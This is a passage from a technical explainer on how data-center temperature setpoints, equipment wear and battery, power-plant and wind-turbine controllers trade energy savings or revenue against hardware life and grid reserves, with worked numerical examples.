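ASHRAE has loosened some parts of its guidance and tightened others. According to ASHRAE Journal, the first edition in 2004 recommended 20 to 25 °C. The 2008 edition widened this to 18 to 27 °C, which is still the recommended range for ordinary equipment. The 2012 edition added classes A3 and A4, largely so that companies could cool data centers without mechanical refrigeration. The 2021 edition added a stricter class, H1. It also raised the recommended limit on relative humidity from 60 to 70 percent for rooms where test strips of copper and silver corrode slowly, and lowered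 it to 50 percent for other rooms. Since 2024 ASHRAE has been moving the guidance into an online encyclopedia, according to its *Data Center Resource Page*.

In *Looking for the x-factor in data center efficiency*, Bizo (2023) writes for the advisory firm Uptime Institute that operators gradually raised typical server room temperatures from 18–20 °C to 22–25 °C over about a decade. The recommended maximum stayed at 27 °C, so the margin below it shrank from 7–9 °C to 2–5 °C.

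### Who raised the temperature, and why

The Green Grid (2013), an industry association, said that rising energy costs and expected carbon taxes had prompted a rethinking of tight cooling. *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that each additional degree cuts energy consumption by 2 to 5 percent, and a report that Microsoft saved $250,000 a year by warming one data center by two to four degrees. Energy Star, a US government program, advises operators to raise temperatures because warmer rooms can be cooled with outdoor air for more of the year.

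Equinix, which rents data-center space to other companies, announced in December 2022 that it would raise its operating temperatures toward 27 °C. In 2023 Singapore published guidance for running data centers in its tropical climate at 26 °C or above. In a rented room, the company that sets the temperature usually does not own the servers, so any extra wear may fall on customers who did not choose the temperature.

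ASHRAE's ranges are voluntary, and the guidelines include a method for owners to set their own by weighing energy use against failures, noise and performance. Equipment makers have a large say in the standard ranges because, according to Upsite, thermal and research engineers from the major manufacturers make up most of the subcommittee that supplies the technical information. These companies have some reason to be cautious, since they repair equipment that fails under warranty.

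If managers raise a room's temperature limit from 25 to 27 °C, a controller that has been running the room at the old limit will let it warm to the new one. The controller can use those two degrees only because the managers raised the limit.

### The x-factor and a worked year

The x-factor is ASHRAE's estimate of how the yearly rate of hardware failures changes with the temperature of the air entering a server, compared with constant operation at 20 °C. It rests on data from equipment vendors. A value of 1.24 means 24 percent more failures. For a year of varying temperatures, engineers weight each value x by the hours h spent at that temperature:

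X = Σ(h·x) / Σh

The x-factors below are the ASHRAE Journal (2023) values for an average server. The hours are invented. One room stays at 25 °C all year, and the other's temperature varies with the weather.

| Inlet temperature | x-factor | Hours, constant room | Hours, room that follows the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0.72 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 20 °C | 1.00 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 25 °C | 1.24 | 8,760 | 1,500 |
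| 30 °C | 1.42 | 0 | 760 |
| Whole year | | 1.24 | 0.95 |

The second room, where the temperature follows the weather, spends a total of one month at 30 °C, yet its expected failure rate is lower than that of a room held at 20 °C. Vendors don't publish their baseline failure rates, but Bizo uses 4 percent a year as an example. With that baseline, 1,000 servers would have 40 failures a year at a constant 20 °C, about 50 at 25 °C and 38 in the second room. Most would be failures of single components, often ones with a spare, rather than whole systems.

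ASHRAE Journal (2024) describes a design with a low x-factor, about 0.96, because it spends some 3,000 hours a year between 15 and 18 °C. Raising its minimum temperature to 18 °C to stay inside the recommended range would increase the x-factor to 1.02.

A controller could lose the benefit of the cool hours in the same way. If keeping the room at 27.5 °C through the winter saved even a little energy, a controller that didn't account for wear would keep it there, and the x-factor would be 1.34 instead of 0.95. Keeping the room that warm would not always save energy, though. Google's data-center program, for example, learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

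Bizo thinks the industry overprotects its hardware. In his example of a data center in Washington, DC, cooled mainly by evaporation, the room would exceed 25 °C for only about 320 hours a year. He argues that the greatest benefit of accepting these warmer hours is that companies can install less cooling equipment, or even no chillers.

ASHRAE Journal (2023) estimates that leaving two chillers out of a data center with 1,000 kW of equipment saves $910,000. However, servers need more airflow when the air is warmer, and the additional air handlers cost $471,690, so the net saving is about $438,000. An operator can reverse a higher setpoint in minutes, but adding the omitted chillers would take much longer. The building would also run warmest on the hottest days, when the remaining cooling equipment has the least spare capacity.

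### Evidence from working servers

Traditional reliability models predict that failure rates double with every 10 to 15 °C of warming. El-Sayed and colleagues tested this on disk replacements at 19 Google data centers between 2007 and 2009. Below an internal disk temperature of 50 °C, failures rose roughly linearly and much more slowly than these models predict. The researchers fitted slopes for ten combinations of disk model and data center. Dividing each slope by the average failure rate gives a median of about 2 percent more failures per °C, with a range from 5 percent fewer to 10 percent more.

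Newer studies of a different company's disks give a similar figure. Siemroth and Park (2026), in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, analyzed about 443,000 drives at the storage company Backblaze. Among drives of the same manufacturer, installation year and capacity, each additional degree raised the failure rate by 2.1 percent, so five degrees would add about 11 percent. The x-factor rises by 24 percent between 20 and 25 °C, but it covers all of a server's components, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

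Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, studied 504,624 Backblaze drives. Among drives of the same model and age, the failure rate rose steadily with temperature, and drives at 38 °C or more failed at 1.76 times the rate of those below 22 °C. The raw data misleadingly showed the most frequent failures among both the coolest and the warmest drives, because different models run at different temperatures. These are temperatures inside the drive, not in the room, and Amer and Long caution that a warm drive may just be in a worse location.

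Temperature was still a weak predictor of which drives would fail. Drives whose own monitoring had shown a warning by the end of the previous month failed at 27 times the rate of similar drives without one. Operators trying to prevent data loss can therefore learn more from these warnings than from room temperature.

El-Sayed and colleagues found no clear link between average temperature and either memory errors or server outages. Temperature variation seemed to matter more. In a cluster at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the half of the servers with the most variable temperatures had significantly more outages. Uneven workloads may have caused both the variation and the outages, so the finding doesn't prove that temperature swings damage servers. It still casts some doubt on the worked year, because the x-factor calculation gives the same result for a room whose temperature changes every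 day as for one whose temperature changes only with the seasons.

Overall, the field evidence supports running server rooms warmer. Raising the temperature a few degrees within the recommended range appears to cause a modest increase in failures, which a company can estimate and compare with its energy savings.

### When server fans cancel the saving

El-Sayed and colleagues also tested a Dell server in a heated chamber. Its power use stayed constant until the surrounding air reached 30 °C, then rose by as much as 50 percent before leveling off at 40 °C. Most of the increase came from the fans, which responded to the temperature of the incoming air even when the server was idle and its processor was cool. Better fan control could have avoided some of this waste.

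Raising the room temperature saves energy only while each additional degree reduces cooling power by more than it increases server power. Suppose the servers use 100 units of power at 30 °C and the cooling uses 15. If one more degree cuts cooling power by 4 percent, it saves 0.6 units. But if server power rises by 50 percent, spread evenly over the next ten degrees, each degree adds 5 units, so total power would rise by 4.4 units. For servers like these, the most efficient temperature is close to the point where their fans begin to speed up.

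Some servers reach that point well before the rest. In the data centers that El-Sayed and colleagues studied, the hottest 5 percent of machines were typically about 5 °C hotter than the median machine, and the hottest 1 percent were 8 to 10 °C hotter.

### How long a room lasts without cooling

A warmer room also leaves less time to respond when cooling stops. If the heat load is P and the room's air, equipment and structure absorb C units of heat per degree, the temperature rises at a rate of P/C. The time left before a limit is therefore

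time = (limit − starting temperature) · C / P

If a room warms by 2 °C a minute, it takes 5 minutes to go from 22 °C to the A1 allowable limit of 32 °C, and 2.5 minutes from 27 °C. If a company installs denser servers that give off four times the heat, and the room's heat capacity stays about the same, the room warms by 8 °C a minute.

| Warming rate | Time to 32 °C from 22 °C | Time to 32 °C from 27 °C |
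|---|---|---|
| 2 °C a minute | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 4 °C a minute | 2.5 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 8 °C a minute | 75 seconds | 38 seconds |

Chillers often need several minutes to restart after a power interruption. If the restart takes four minutes, only the room in the top left of the table stays below the temperature limit. Raising the setpoint by five degrees halves the time before a room reaches the limit, and quadrupling the heat cuts it to a quarter. An operator who has kept the same setpoint for ten years but switched to servers that produce more heat may therefore have lost more response time than one who raised the setpoint.

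The real temperature curve is less regular, because air warms quickly at first and heavy equipment then slows the rise. Servers don't necessarily fail at 32 °C, and most shut themselves down at their own critical temperature. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a warmer room leaves operators less time to shut servers down cleanly before that happens.

The x-factor does not capture the risk of brief overheating. Ten minutes at 40 °C adds almost nothing to a yearly average but could shut down a whole room. A company that sets its temperature by comparing the x-factor with the electricity bill accounts for hardware wear but not for the time available to respond if cooling fails.

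Companies can make up for the lost time with a tank of chilled water. A room that produces 100 kW of heat releases 24 megajoules during four minutes without a chiller. About 570 liters of chilled water can absorb this heat while warming by 10 °C, provided that batteries keep the pumps and fans running. A low setpoint also protects the room as a side effect, but it uses more energy all year.

### Two cooling outages

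On July 19, 2022, when temperatures in Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, several redundant cooling systems failed at once in one of Google's London data centers. Google shut down part of the site to protect the machines. In its incident report, Google attributed the shutdown to the cooling failures and the extreme heat.

In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center near Chicago halted trading for about ten hours at CME, a large derivatives exchange. CyrusOne attributed the cooling failure to a fault in the chiller plant that affected several cooling units.

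Neither explanation mentions the room's temperature setpoint, so the two outages are not evidence that warmer rooms cause failures. In an interruption lasting hours, a cooler room would have added only a few minutes for an orderly shutdown. Those minutes matter most in short interruptions, when the cooling returns just before or just after the servers overheat. Companies have less reason to publish reports on the cases where cooling returned in time.

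Both failures involved several cooling units at once. Spare units protect against independent faults, but a heat wave strains every unit on the site, and a fault in a shared plant can stop them all.

### Warm-water cooling

Many dense AI servers are now cooled by liquid flowing through metal plates attached to the chips. ASHRAE classifies such equipment by the warmest water the building may supply. The classes are W17, W27, W32, W40 and W45, each named for its limit in °C, and W+ for anything hotter. According to Upsite, some manufacturers had claimed the old class W4, which extended to 45 °C, for equipment whose actual limit was somewhere between 32 and 45 °C. The fifth edition of ASHRAE's guidelines requires equipment to run at full speed across the range of its class, so designers can rely on the stated limit.

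Liquid cooling can create a large temperature margin at the chip. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The liquid-cooled processors ran at 41 to 50 °C and the air-cooled ones at 54 to 72 °C, and the liquid-cooled server performed 17 percent better. An operator can keep this margin or use it to supply warmer water. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes supercomputer operators who chose to run chips just below the temperature at which the chips automatically slow down, so that the site could rely on outdoor cooling in less favorable weather.

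Warmer water does not always make a site more fragile, because in most climates outdoor air can cool water at 40 °C without a chiller, so a chiller failure no longer matters. If cooling of the water does stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms gradually. A 1,000-liter loop with 100 kW of servers attached warms by about 1.4 °C a minute. A pump failure is much more urgent, so for these servers a reliable flow of water can matter more than a few degrees of water temperature. If a 1 kW chip and its metal plate absorb 1 kilojoule per degree, the chip warms by 1 °C every second once the flow stops.

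The water temperature that minimizes energy use may also be well below the equipment's limit. El-Sayed and colleagues' air-cooled server had negligible leakage, the current that chips waste as they heat up. For modern AI servers, *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) estimates that leakage becomes significant. As the water gets warmer, cooling energy keeps falling, but total energy reaches a minimum and then rises. In warmer regions, raising the temperature still saves energy because it allows much more cooling by outdoor air. A controller would stop at the minimum only if its objective included the servers' electricity use.

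## Batteries, turbines and chillers: wear missing from the objective

Limits on temperature or power apply at each moment, but wear adds up over years. A controller can therefore obey every limit and still halve the life of equipment, as in the earlier example of a refinery pipe that corrodes twice as fast at a permitted temperature.

Wear has several causes. Repeated cycling damages equipment, as when a battery charges and discharges or a boiler heats up and cools down. Running equipment hot or under heavy load damages it even when conditions are steady. Frequent small movements wear out valves, fan drives and the motors that turn a wind turbine toward the wind. Reducing one kind of wear can increase another. For example, a controller that keeps a chiller's load steady by constantly adjusting a valve reduces wear on the chiller but increases it on the valve.

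### A battery that trades electricity

Owners of grid batteries make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Suppose a replacement battery costs $200 per kWh of capacity and lasts 5,000 full cycles of charging and discharging. One MWh of capacity then costs $200,000, so each MWh delivered uses up

200,000 / 5,000 = $40

of battery. If the controller buys at $20 and sells at $50, the trading account shows a profit of $30, but the owner has lost $10. Energy lost in charging would add to the loss.

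Let p be the price of electricity in each hour, b the energy bought and s the energy sold. A controller that ignores wear maximizes

Σ p·(s − b)

and one that accounts for it maximizes

Σ [p·(s − b) − k·s]

where k is the wear price, here $40 per MWh. *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages* (2025) describes such a cost as friction, because the battery then trades only when the price spread exceeds the wear.

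Suppose the market offers a 1 MWh battery three trades a day, with spreads of $90, $50 and $30.

| | No wear price | k = $40 | k = $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles a day | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Trading income a day | $170 | $140 | $90 |
| True wear cost a day | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| Income less wear | $50 | $60 | $50 |
| Years until the battery wears out | 4.6 | 6.8 | 13.7 |

In this example, doubling the wear price does as much harm as leaving it out. The owner is more likely to notice the overuse caused by leaving it out, because a worn-out battery is easier to see than a missed trade.

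Published prices for battery wear vary. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (2026) uses €36.5 per MWh for a battery in the German market. *Averaging favors MPC* (2025) calculates €84 per MWh for a home battery by dividing its €4,000 price, minus a €400 resale value, by the 42,690 kWh its warranty covers.

### Depth, charge level and temperature

A single wear price is the same for all delivered energy, but deep cycles usually do more damage than shallow ones. If damage rises with the square of the depth, ten cycles that each use a tenth of the battery deliver as much energy as one full cycle but cause 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times the damage. The true wear cost of those shallow cycles is then $4 per MWh instead of $40.

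Because wear depends on the depth of each cycle, it is also hard to say which action caused it. Suppose a battery falls from 90 percent charge to 60, recovers to 70 and then falls to 20. The standard method, rainflow counting, treats this as a small cycle between 60 and 70 inside a large swing from 90 to 20, so the damage from the last discharge depends on how full the battery was hours earlier.

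This is awkward for RL, which works best when a reward quickly follows an action. In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) gave their learner a substitute penalty at every step, based on the current cycle's depth so far. They then measured the actual wear by rainflow counting. Their two simulated batteries shared frequency regulation, charging or discharging within seconds to balance the grid's supply and demand.

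The test used a recorded signal from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. For the largest pair of batteries, total wear was 55 percent lower than under a rule that split the work by capacity, and 22 percent lower than under a one-step-ahead rule. For the smallest pair, the learner only matched the one-step-ahead rule. The batteries always had to deliver as much of the requested power as they could, so the learner reduced wear by dividing the work better.

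Batteries also age while idle, and they usually do so faster when they are warm or nearly full. A more complete wear term therefore adds two parts:

wear = f(depth, power, temperature) for each cycle + g(charge level, temperature) for each hour

A controller without the second part may keep a battery full for hours while it waits for a high price. It may also let the cells run warmer to save electricity on cooling, which ages them faster. Suppose this saves $10 a day but the cells lose an extra 2 percent of their capacity a year. If a $200,000 battery needs replacing after losing 20 percent, the extra ageing costs $20,000 a year, or about $55 a day.

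### Revenue and lifetime under both objectives

Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, simulated a 5 MWh battery in Great Britain for up to 20 years, using 2024 market data. The battery traded electricity and sold frequency services until its capacity fell to 80 percent of the original. The last column below shows revenue divided by years in service.

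| How the controller treated ageing | Years to 80% capacity | Lifetime revenue | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 13.8 | £4.02 million | £291,000 |
| Daily cycle cap | 15.2 | £4.38 million | £288,000 |
| Simple wear price, cycling only | Over 20 | £4.92 million | £246,000 |
| Simple wear price, cycling and idle ageing | Over 20 | £4.60 million | £230,000 |
| Detailed wear price, cycling only | 16.6 | £4.76 million | £287,000 |
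| Detailed wear price, cycling and idle ageing | 18.7 | £5.32 million | £285,000 |

The controller that ignored ageing earned the most per year but the least over the battery's lifetime, because the battery wore out almost five years earlier than with the best wear price. The simple wear prices overstated the damage and made the controller too cautious, so the battery earned 14 to 19 percent less a year than with the best price. Adding idle ageing made the simple price worse and the detailed price better. All these results assume perfect knowledge of future prices, so real revenues would be lower.

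A controller trained to trade energy may use a battery heavily when nothing discourages it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (2024) trained RL controllers for a 2 MWh battery on Belgian prices from 2022. The best one ran 3.6 cycles a day and earned €1,148. When a backup controller capped it at 1.1 cycles a day by blocking further discharges, it ran 0.9 cycles a day and earned €486. At these rates, the battery would reach 5,000 cycles in 3.8 years without the cap and in about 15 years with it.

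The cap raised income per cycle from €314 to €542 but prevented many profitable trades. The 2.7 extra cycles run without the cap earned about €245 each, while a full cycle of this battery costs €80 at a wear price of €40 per MWh. The median price that year was roughly €220 per MWh, and in a calmer market the same extra cycles might well lose money.

*Learning to control a battery through reinforcement* (Neves, Čović and Cremer, 2025) compared home-battery learners with and without information about the battery's health. The uninformed learner's profit was 13 percent below that of an imaginary battery that never aged. The informed learner came within 4 percent, and its battery lasted 20 percent longer. Its reward did not include a price for wear, so the gain apparently came from using information about the battery's declining health to adjust to its shrinking usable range.

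Batteries can be made to last longer with little loss of revenue. Gokhale and Bhela (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Participation of Battery Storage in Frequency Regulation Markets*, simulated a battery using PJM's 2023 signal and prices. Offering less capacity when the battery was likely to become very full or very empty lengthened its life by 31 percent and reduced revenue by 2.2 percent. A separate method, which kept the bids constant but followed the grid's signal slightly less exactly, lengthened battery life by 10 to 27 percent and changed revenue by at most 0.2 percent.

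### Starting and stopping power plants

Coal and gas plants also suffer wear when they shut down for a few hours, because their metal parts expand and contract with each start and eventually crack. In *The Cost of Cycling Coal Fired Power Plants*, Lefton and Besuner plot boiler-tube leaks at a 600 MW coal unit against its number of starts.

According to figures from EUCI, a training company for the energy industry, starting a medium-size coal unit has an expected cost of $225 per MW of capacity after less than a day offline, $277 after one to five days, and $417 from cold. At $225 per MW, restarting a 500 MW unit costs $112,500.

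Suppose the unit's minimum output is 200 MW and the market price is $10 per MWh below its running cost for eight hours overnight. Staying on at minimum output loses 10 × 200 × 8 = $16,000. A scheduling program that omits the start cost would shut the unit down to save that money, and the owner would pay seven times as much for the restart. Shutting down saves money only when the overnight loss exceeds about $70 per MWh.

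Gas plants usually cost less to start, so the decision is closer. Suppose a 400 MW gas plant costs $50 per MW to start, or $20,000, and would lose the same $16,000 by running overnight. It should stay on. If the program uses a start cost of $30 per MW, or $12,000, it shuts the plant down, which loses $4,000 each time. The engineering consultancy Intertek APTECH published generic cycling costs for such programs as lower bounds, and cautioned that even plants built for quick starts are not cheap to cycle. A program that treats a lower bound as the actual cost will tend to start plants too often.

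Competition can also push owners to leave wear out of their market bids. According to Power Magazine, plants that do this often incur costs far above the short-term profit, and those costs may not appear until years later. By then, a bid that covered the true cost might be too high to win. EUCI reports that the average coal unit had about two cold starts a year in 2008 and four in 2018.

### Wind farms that steer their wakes

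A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air behind it. A farm's controller can turn a front turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake partly misses the turbine behind it. The front turbine loses some power, but the farm as a whole can produce more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) trains a controller for power alone, though it acknowledges that operators of real farms must also consider structural loads and component life.

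Moving a wake partly off a turbine can increase the load fluctuations on its blades, because they then pass through slow and fast air on every turn. *Inter-turbine spacing and flow unsteadiness effects on wake-induced blade dynamics* (2026) found that turbines partly inside a wake had the worst trade-off between power and load fluctuations. Turbines fully inside the wake lost power but had smaller load fluctuations.

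In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained RL controllers for three simulated turbines in a row. Without a load limit, the farm produced more power, while fatigue loads at the blade roots generally rose on the second turbine and fell on the first. They then penalized loads that exceeded the highest load under ordinary control by more than 10, 20 or 30 percent.

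These percentages understate the possible damage. Engineers express a varying load as the constant repeated load that would cause the same fatigue. Damage rises with that load raised to a power m, commonly about 4 for steel and 10 for fiberglass blades.

| Increase in load | Damage to steel (m = 4) | Damage to a blade (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 2.1 times | 6.2 times |
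| 30% | 2.9 times | 13.8 times |

The extra damage occurs only when the wind blows along the row. If those hours account for 5 percent of the year's fatigue, a 10 percent load increase during them adds about 8 percent to the yearly total, and a 30 percent increase adds 64 percent. The limit also applies only to the highest load among the three turbines, so the load on a lightly loaded turbine may rise by much more than 10 percent.

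In a 50-minute simulated test with unfamiliar turbulence, the controllers with 20 and 30 percent limits mostly reduced the added load. The controller with the 10 percent limit sometimes exceeded that limit and produced more power than the one with the 20 percent limit. This is only one test, but it shows that a stricter limit in the reward doesn't guarantee gentler operation.

### Wear prices and their errors

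The right price to put on today's wear is the future income the owner will lose because of it. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) points out that this depends on future electricity prices and on how the battery will age, both of which are unknown.

The cost of wear also changes over the battery's life. Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, explain that both RL and predictive control struggle to weigh trading income, which arrives within minutes or hours, against wear costs that appear over years. Their method calculates in advance what the remaining battery is worth at 100 levels of health, then uses those values in each hourly decision. In tests on historical French data, it earned over 10 percent more than the better of two methods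 with a constant wear price, even after the team had tuned that price.

Owners can't easily check the wear price against experience either. In Energy-Storage.news' *‘Unfettered optimism’ on US BESS degradation hits wall of operational reality*, Ty Fenton of the battery software company FlexGen explains that a capacity test measures the combined effect of cell wear and imbalance between cells. An owner who mistakes imbalance for wear will set the wear price too high.

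A high wear price can stop a battery from trading altogether. In *An Integrated Optimization Framework for Smart Charging of Electric Bus Fleets* (2025), buses that could sell power back to the grid never did so once the objective included wear. That may be right for a bus, which needs its battery for driving, but a wear price set too high would produce the same result.

### Caps, warranties and movement penalties

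A cap on daily cycles limits battery wear without putting a price on it. This can work fairly well because the first cycle usually captures the most valuable trades. In *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets* (2025), one cycle a day earned about €340 on average and a second added only €130. But a daily cap allows a nearly worthless cycle on a calm day and blocks a valuable one on a volatile day. Philip Goethe of the trading firm Suena told Energy-Storage.news, in *‘Cycle limits are major cap on revenues’*, that three cycles a day might make sense on perhaps 20 to 30 days a year.

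Limits on starts have the same weakness. Suppose starting a chiller causes $20 of wear, and switching it off saves $5 an hour. Switching it off saves money overall only if it stays off for more than four hours. The two-hour rule in the commercial buildings described earlier would permit a two-hour stop that loses $10.

Many owners base their cycle caps on the battery's warranty. According to Energy-Storage.news, lifetime limits often average 1.8 to 2 cycles a day. In ESS News' *Making BESS warranties work* (2025), Jürgen Pfalzer of the trading company enspired estimates that raising a limit by a third, from 1.5 to 2 cycles a day, increases revenue by about 11 percent.

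A warranty limit on battery cycles can become a target for the optimizer. EnBW, an energy company that has invested in enspired, explains in *enspired battery optimization* that if a battery has 550 cycles a year available, the program aims to use them. Unused cycles don't carry over, so under the contract there is no gain in saving one for a better opportunity the next year. EnBW would prefer a cycle budget for the battery's whole life.

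Contract terms can also penalize a small increase in battery cycling as if it were a large one. In *Are conventional BESS degradation guarantees restricting asset value?*, Faisal Mohd of the battery supplier Envision Energy describes guarantees with steps at 1, 1.5 and 2 cycles a day. An owner who averages 1.01 may receive the weaker guarantee for 1.5. A controller programmed to account for this rule would either stop at exactly 1 or, having passed it, go on to 1.5.

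Designers often penalize the movement of valves, fans and turbines. If the penalty grows with the square of each move, one move of 10 units adds 100, while ten moves of 1 unit add 10 in total. This favors many small adjustments, even though the valve travels just as far and starts moving ten times as often. A penalty on total distance treats the two cases alike, and a fixed penalty per move favors the single large move. The right penalty depends on whether travel, starts or sudden force causes the wear.

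For wind turbines, *SCaLE* (2026) notes that turning the heavy housing at the top of the tower causes fatigue. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of simulated wind farms for testing RL, limits the time each turbine spends moving and also penalizes blade loads. If the limit on movement is too strict, a turbine may respond late to a change in wind and spend longer in a position that damages it.

### When using up equipment makes sense

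Owners can have good reason to use a battery heavily, even if that wears it out sooner. A battery ages even when unused, better models replace it, and money earned this year is worth more than money earned in 15 years. One operator asked Energy-Storage.news, "Could we just cycle as hard as possible and buy new cells?"

In Xia and colleagues' results, ignoring wear earned about £6,400 more a year than the best wear price, but required a new battery every 13.8 years instead of every 18.7. These figures imply that, without discounting, the two strategies break even when a replacement costs roughly £67 per kWh. Below that, ignoring wear is more profitable. Discounting can also favour ignoring wear, but only at high rates. Over a single battery's life, the detailed wear price that included idle ageing remained best up to a discount rate of about 15 percent, and ignoring wear became best only near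 20 percent.

The $40 wear price in the battery example could therefore be too high. If the owner expects a replacement in ten years to cost $100 per kWh and discounts future costs at 8 percent a year, the present cost is about $46 per kWh, or roughly $9 per MWh over 5,000 cycles. The $30 spread then becomes profitable. Wear still has a cost, and *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that it belongs in today's decisions even though the owner pays for the replacement only at the end.

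This reasoning works when the owner bears the whole cost and the equipment fails harmlessly. A battery that holds a little less energy each year mostly costs its owner money. But Xia and colleagues note that engineers associate going past the 80 percent threshold with faster, less predictable ageing and greater safety risks. An owner who keeps an old battery running because it still makes money takes a risk that the replacement cost doesn't include. Cracked turbine blades and high-pressure steam pipes can also injure people.

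Wear also affects safety when the equipment protects something else. Some data centers could earn money by letting the grid use their backup batteries. If a battery runs the cooling pumps for five minutes when new, it may last only four at 80 percent capacity, and a chiller that takes four and a half minutes to restart will no longer be running before the battery is empty. The cost of new cells does not account for the servers that overheat in those 30 seconds.

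A price on wear cannot protect such equipment alone, because a high enough electricity price will always outweigh it. *Advances in Battery Energy Storage Management* (2026) describes a controller that may choose a damaging deep discharge when electricity is extremely expensive. That choice is sensible if it only shortens the battery's life. Where failure could hurt someone or disable a backup, the owner needs regular inspections and a fixed condition for retiring the part, which the controller cannot override to earn more revenue.

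## Power grids: many controllers drawing on one reserve

A controller that trades a battery's energy too aggressively mostly wears out the owner's battery, but it also uses up some of the grid's ability to absorb sudden changes, which everyone on the grid shares. A controller can keep its own device within every limit and still help exhaust that ability.

### Frequency, voltage and reserves

Power grids carry alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When generators produce more than customers use, spinning machines speed up and the frequency rises, and when there is a shortage it falls. Apart from brief local differences, the frequency is the same across a whole connected grid, which in continental Europe extends from Portugal to Turkey.

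Voltage differs from place to place. It depends heavily on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line can produce more than it absorbs. A power station in Poland can help correct the frequency in Spain but is too far away to correct the voltage there.

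Operators pay some plants and batteries to hold capacity back and change their output automatically when the frequency moves. Continental Europe has traditionally sized the first of these reserves for the worst expected combination of outages, according to Luxembourg's regulator, ILR (2025). *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), puts the reserve at 3 GW. A deviation of 0.1 Hz activates half of it, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The whole reserve is therefore in use at 0.2 Hz, and each 15 MW of imbalance moves the frequency by about a thousandth of a hertz (1 mHz).

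### One hundred batteries

Suppose 100 batteries of 10 MW each are charging at full power when the electricity price jumps, and all of them switch to full discharge. Each battery stays within its rating but changes its output by 20 MW, from −10 to +10, so together they shift the grid's power balance by 2,000 MW.

ENTSO-E's study treats the loss of 3 GW of generation or 2 GW of consumption as a normal emergency. The batteries create a 2 GW surplus, equivalent to that loss of consumption. If the frequency starts at 50 Hz, then at 15 MW per mHz it settles about 133 mHz higher, at 50.133 Hz, and the reserve is sufficient. If the frequency was already 75 mHz too high, it reaches 50.208 Hz and the reserve is used up. ENTSO-E similarly found that a normal emergency was likely to cause trouble if the frequency was already more than 50 to 100 mHz off.

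The number of batteries matters less than whether they act together. Suppose each battery is equally likely to swing up or down by s = 20 MW, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the total is

s · √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

With N = 100 and independent decisions, this is 200 MW. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 660 MW, and a common signal that all the batteries follow raises it to 2,000 MW. No battery's objective or limits include the total.

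Spreading the response over time helps a great deal. The ramp rates in the table cover the range given in *Betriebliche Anforderungen an Batteriespeichersysteme mit Anschluss am Höchstspannungsnetz* (2026), the German transmission operators' operating requirements for large batteries.

| How the batteries switch | Change in the first 30 seconds | Time for the full swing |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2,000 MW | Seconds |
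| At random moments over 10 minutes | About 100 MW | 10 minutes |
| Ramping at 20% of rated power a minute | 100 MW | 10 minutes |
| Ramping at 6% of rated power a minute | 30 MW | 33 minutes |

The slower responses give other plants time to adjust. They don't reduce the final 2,000 MW, so somebody still has to cut generation or use the extra power.

Germany already has enough batteries for the example. EWI's *Nutzen von Batteriespeichern im zukünftigen Stromsystem* (2026) reports 3.2 GW of large batteries in operation in April 2026 and another 78 GW for which grid operators have promised connections. Many of those projects may never be built, but the example's 100 batteries would make up little more than 1 percent of that 78 GW.

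### The 50.2 Hz rule

The frequency in the example ended just above 50.2 Hz. This was once dangerous in Germany because, until 2011, solar installations there had a switch that shut them off at exactly 50.2 Hz. BMWi cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys, which found that about 9 GW of solar power could disconnect at once on a sunny day.

The rule was a local safety measure. ENTSO-E explains that small generators used frequency to detect when their neighborhood had lost its connection to the main grid, so that they would not keep an isolated network live and endanger people. Shutting off a few solar panels when there is too much power is also harmless. But if the 100 batteries had pushed the frequency past 50.2 Hz, the loss of 9,000 MW of solar would have turned a surplus of 2,000 MW into a shortage of 7,000 MW, more than twice the reserve.

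These devices tripped according to a fixed rule, without learning or optimizing anything. The margin shrank because people installed more panels with the same setting, so an engineer who inspected any single installation would have found nothing wrong.

Germany passed a law requiring grid operators to retrofit the installations. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) counted about 315,000 units to change. Its options included reducing output gradually as the frequency rose and giving each type of inverter (the device that connects a panel to the grid) its own randomly chosen shut-off frequency. If 9 GW of shut-offs were spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 Hz, a rise to 50.25 Hz would disconnect 450 MW.

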